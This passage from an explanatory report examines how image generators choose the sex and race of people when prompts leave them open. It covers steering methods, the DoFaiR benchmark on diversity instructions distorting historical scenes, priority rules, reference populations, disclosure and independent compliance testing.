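The third method steers the picture while the model is drawing it. Raza and colleagues cite Fair Diffusion as a system that moves a model towards target ratios after release, without retraining. In its simplest form, steering adds one more term to the guidance formula for diffusion models:

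steered prediction = guided prediction + *s* × (prediction with "woman" − prediction without prompt)

The number *s* sets the strength of the push. For each picture, a program first randomly picks "woman" or "man" according to the target, and the extra term then pushes every step of the image generation toward that choice. If *s* is too small, the default remains, and if it is too large, the picture's quality may drop.

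OpenAI used a related technique in DALL·E 3 to reduce sexual images. When a classifier flagged an image as sexual, the system generated it again while steering away from whatever had triggered the flag. According to OpenAI, the rate of such images fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke them. Steering can therefore work in a commercial product, but this form needs a diffusion model. GPT-4o generates images differently, so OpenAI would have to rely on prompts or training there.

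All three methods only make images match a chosen target. If a program applies equal shares to every prompt, each method will produce images of Black women in the German army of 1943 as reliably as images of women engineers.

### When a diversity instruction meets history

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much diversity instructions reduce the factual accuracy of historical scenes. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, each pairing a real event with a group of people who took part, such as the Founding Fathers at the establishment of the United States. A language model proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or sexes were present and which was most common. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

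The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, first with a plain prompt and then with a diversity instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". Software classified the faces into seven racial categories. The main accuracy score is the percentage of those categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out.

After finding that the instructions reduced accuracy, Wan and colleagues tried three repairs, each using GPT-4o to revise the prompt for DALL·E 3. In the first, GPT-4o only reasoned step by step. In the second, it first recalled who had taken part in the event. In the third, a program searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o added the relevant facts to the prompt. The table averages the results for two diversity instructions.

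| DALL·E 3, race | Accuracy | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Instruction and recalled facts | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| Instruction and Wikipedia facts | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The diversity instructions lowered accuracy by about eight points, and the Wikipedia step then raised it by more than that. Even with the plain prompt, DALL·E 3 added more than one racial group that hadn't been there, so removing the diversity instructions wouldn't make it historically reliable.

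The accuracy score also counts categories that are correctly absent, which makes it higher than readers might expect. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows only Black people, five of the seven categories are still correct, so the picture scores 71%. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they aren't the percentage of pictures that are right.

The Wikipedia repair had an advantage because it used the same source and search method as the process that produced the answer key. It might do less well if an independent historian judged the results. Step-by-step reasoning, which Wan and colleagues present as a failure, recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but helped little on gender. In one example, GPT-4o's reasoning included the fact that men had negotiated a 1909 treaty between Britain and Siam, but it then treated the request for diversity as calling for a hypothetical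 scene and added a woman diplomat.

The race results are more reliable than the gender results. One row of gender scores for DALL·E 3 is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error. The paper's main figure, an average loss of 11% in accuracy, covers both race and gender and may include this error.

Developers should have the model look up the facts before anything adds diversity. If they instead tell it to be diverse and rely on it to recall the history, the two instructions conflict, and GPT-4o sometimes put diversity first.

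### What a written rule must settle

A rule needs an order of priority, because a single prompt can give the model several reasons to show different people. The accounts from OpenAI and Google suggest the first two steps and the last one below, and the third covers prompts that state a purpose:

1. Follow any trait the user specifies.
2. If the prompt names a real event, person or period, follow the record.
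3. If the prompt states a purpose or audience, choose people who suit it.
4. Otherwise, draw each open trait at random from the published default shares.

A rule that puts the user's request ahead of historical accuracy lets a theatre director ask for a Black George Washington. Historical accuracy should come before the user's purpose, because people who state a purpose are rarely asking the model to change the facts. If a teacher wants a picture of the Apollo 11 crew on the Moon to inspire girls, the astronauts should still be men, though the model could suggest a picture of women who worked on the mission.

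OpenAI tested historical prompts in which everyone should belong to the same group, such as the Founding Fathers. But a prompt for "a doctor in London in 1955" has no single right answer, since some doctors there were women. The second step therefore needs each group's share at the time as well as fixed facts, and for many times and places nobody has good figures.

#### Reference population

A proportional default needs a year, a job definition and a way to choose the country. OpenAI aims to adapt pictures to the user's location, but a designer in Munich may be making a poster for a hospital in Lagos. A rule could use the place named in the prompt, or if there is none, the stated audience, and only then the user's location. It should also specify a fallback for cases where no statistics exist, so that the model doesn't invent a share.

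An equal default needs less data, but somebody still has to choose which groups to include, because equal shares of six racial categories produce different pictures than equal shares of seven.

#### One person or several

The rule for DALL·E 3 applied to groups whose make-up the user had not specified. Groups are easier to vary than individuals because one picture can show several kinds of people, but a rule that makes every group mixed can greatly overstate a minority's share. Women are about 6% of pilots. If every picture of three pilots includes one woman, women make up 33% of the pilots shown, more than five times their real share.

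A proportional rule would choose each person's gender separately, using the real-world proportions, so most pictures of three pilots would show only men. An equal rule can't split three people evenly, so it has to alternate between pictures with one woman and pictures with two. The developer should state whether the target applies within each picture or across many pictures, so that auditors know what to count.

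#### Disclosure

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. The same reasoning applies to pictures. A useful disclosure would give each group's default share, the source of any statistics and the date of the last change. A sentence such as "when you don't specify, we show equal numbers of women and men" would be enough for most users.

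A document on a company's website won't reach many people who type "a nurse at work". The chatbot could add a short note, with a link to the setting, the first time it chooses a person's sex or race because the prompt didn't specify it. That would also fit the US order's exception for judgments that users can readily find, though the order doesn't require such a note for image generators.

#### Measuring compliance

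If a developer publishes a target, anyone can measure how far the model's pictures are from it. A test should count refusals and report results separately for open prompts, prompts that specify a trait, and historical prompts. A single average score would let good results for pictures of software developers hide mistakes in pictures of German soldiers.

The choice of prompts can change a test's result. OpenAI's early testers mostly got women from DALL·E 3, but in the company's 2025 test, 86% of the pictures of one person showed a man. The early testers typed whatever they wanted, while the later test used prompts such as "a doctor", and OpenAI had changed the system in between. A rule should therefore require the test prompts to be chosen before anyone sees the results, and some of them to be kept secret so that the developer can't tune the model to the test.

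Who runs the test also matters. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. DALL·E 3, for example, scored 92% on OpenAI's own test of historical and similar prompts but made frequent mistakes on DoFaiR. The two tests measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a vendor that can choose its own test has an incentive to choose an easy one.

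Government testing has the opposite risk, that officials could fail a model for political reasons. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and its partners objected to a draft of the purchasing clause because it left "ideological neutrality" undefined and let the government use its own benchmarks. The final clause drops most of that language but keeps the government's right to test for bias, so part of the objection still applies. Having independent testers check models against a published numerical target would make it harder for developers or officials to skew the results.

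### Four prompts under three rules

The table applies a proportional, an equal and a context-dependent rule to four prompts. All three follow the order of priority above and differ only when the earlier steps don't settle what to depict. The figure for engineers is the 15% that van der Linden and colleagues used for the US workforce.

| Prompt | Proportional | Equal | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
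| A German soldier in the 1940s | Almost always a white man | Almost always a white man | Almost always a white man |
| A typical US nurse | Usually a woman | Usually a woman | Usually a woman |
| A children's book about an engineer | A woman in 15 of 100 books | A woman in 50 of 100 books | Ask the user, or offer both |
| A slide with one chief executive | A woman on 33 or 11 of 100 slides | A woman on 50 of 100 slides | Depends on the slide's topic |

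The rules agree on the soldier because they all apply the historical record before the default. Without that step, a rule of equal representation would repeat Gemini's mistake. The German army did include some non-European volunteers, such as those in the Indian Legion, so a picture of a non-European soldier wouldn't always be false, but a user who wants one can ask for it.

The rules also give the same result for the nurse, because "typical" and "US" make clear what the user wants. Most American nurses are women, so a model that showed men half the time would not be following the request. If the user had typed only "a nurse", the proportional and equal rules would give different results. Race is harder even with the word "typical", because a model could show the most common group every time or draw from the real racial mix of nurses, and either would fit the prompt.

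The difference between the rules is clearest in the children's book. A book usually has one main character, so a single random draw decides the engineer's sex on every page. If 1,000 parents made such a book without specifying a sex, about 150 would get a woman under the proportional rule and about 500 under the equal rule. The engineer is fictional, so no historical fact determines which sex to depict.

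It also makes sense for the model to ask here, since a parent who will spend an hour on a book can answer a short question about its hero and may already have a particular child in mind. The stories that Block and colleagues read to children affected the children's associations at least briefly, which is a reason for a context-dependent rule to require more care with a children's book than with a picture for a slide.

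For chief executives, the choice of reference population matters more than the choice between a proportional and an equal rule. Women are 33% of all American chief executives, so switching from a proportional rule to an equal one would change the person's sex on 17 of every 100 slides. Keeping the proportional rule but switching the population from all chief executives to those of the Fortune 500 would change it on 22. A developer who announces a proportional default without naming the population has therefore left the larger decision open.

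The slide's topic can sometimes determine which figure to use. The 11% figure fits a chart about the Fortune 500, and something closer to 33% fits a talk for owners of small firms. If the user types only "a chief executive for my slide", the prompt gives no such context, so the context-dependent rule needs one of the other two rules as a fallback.
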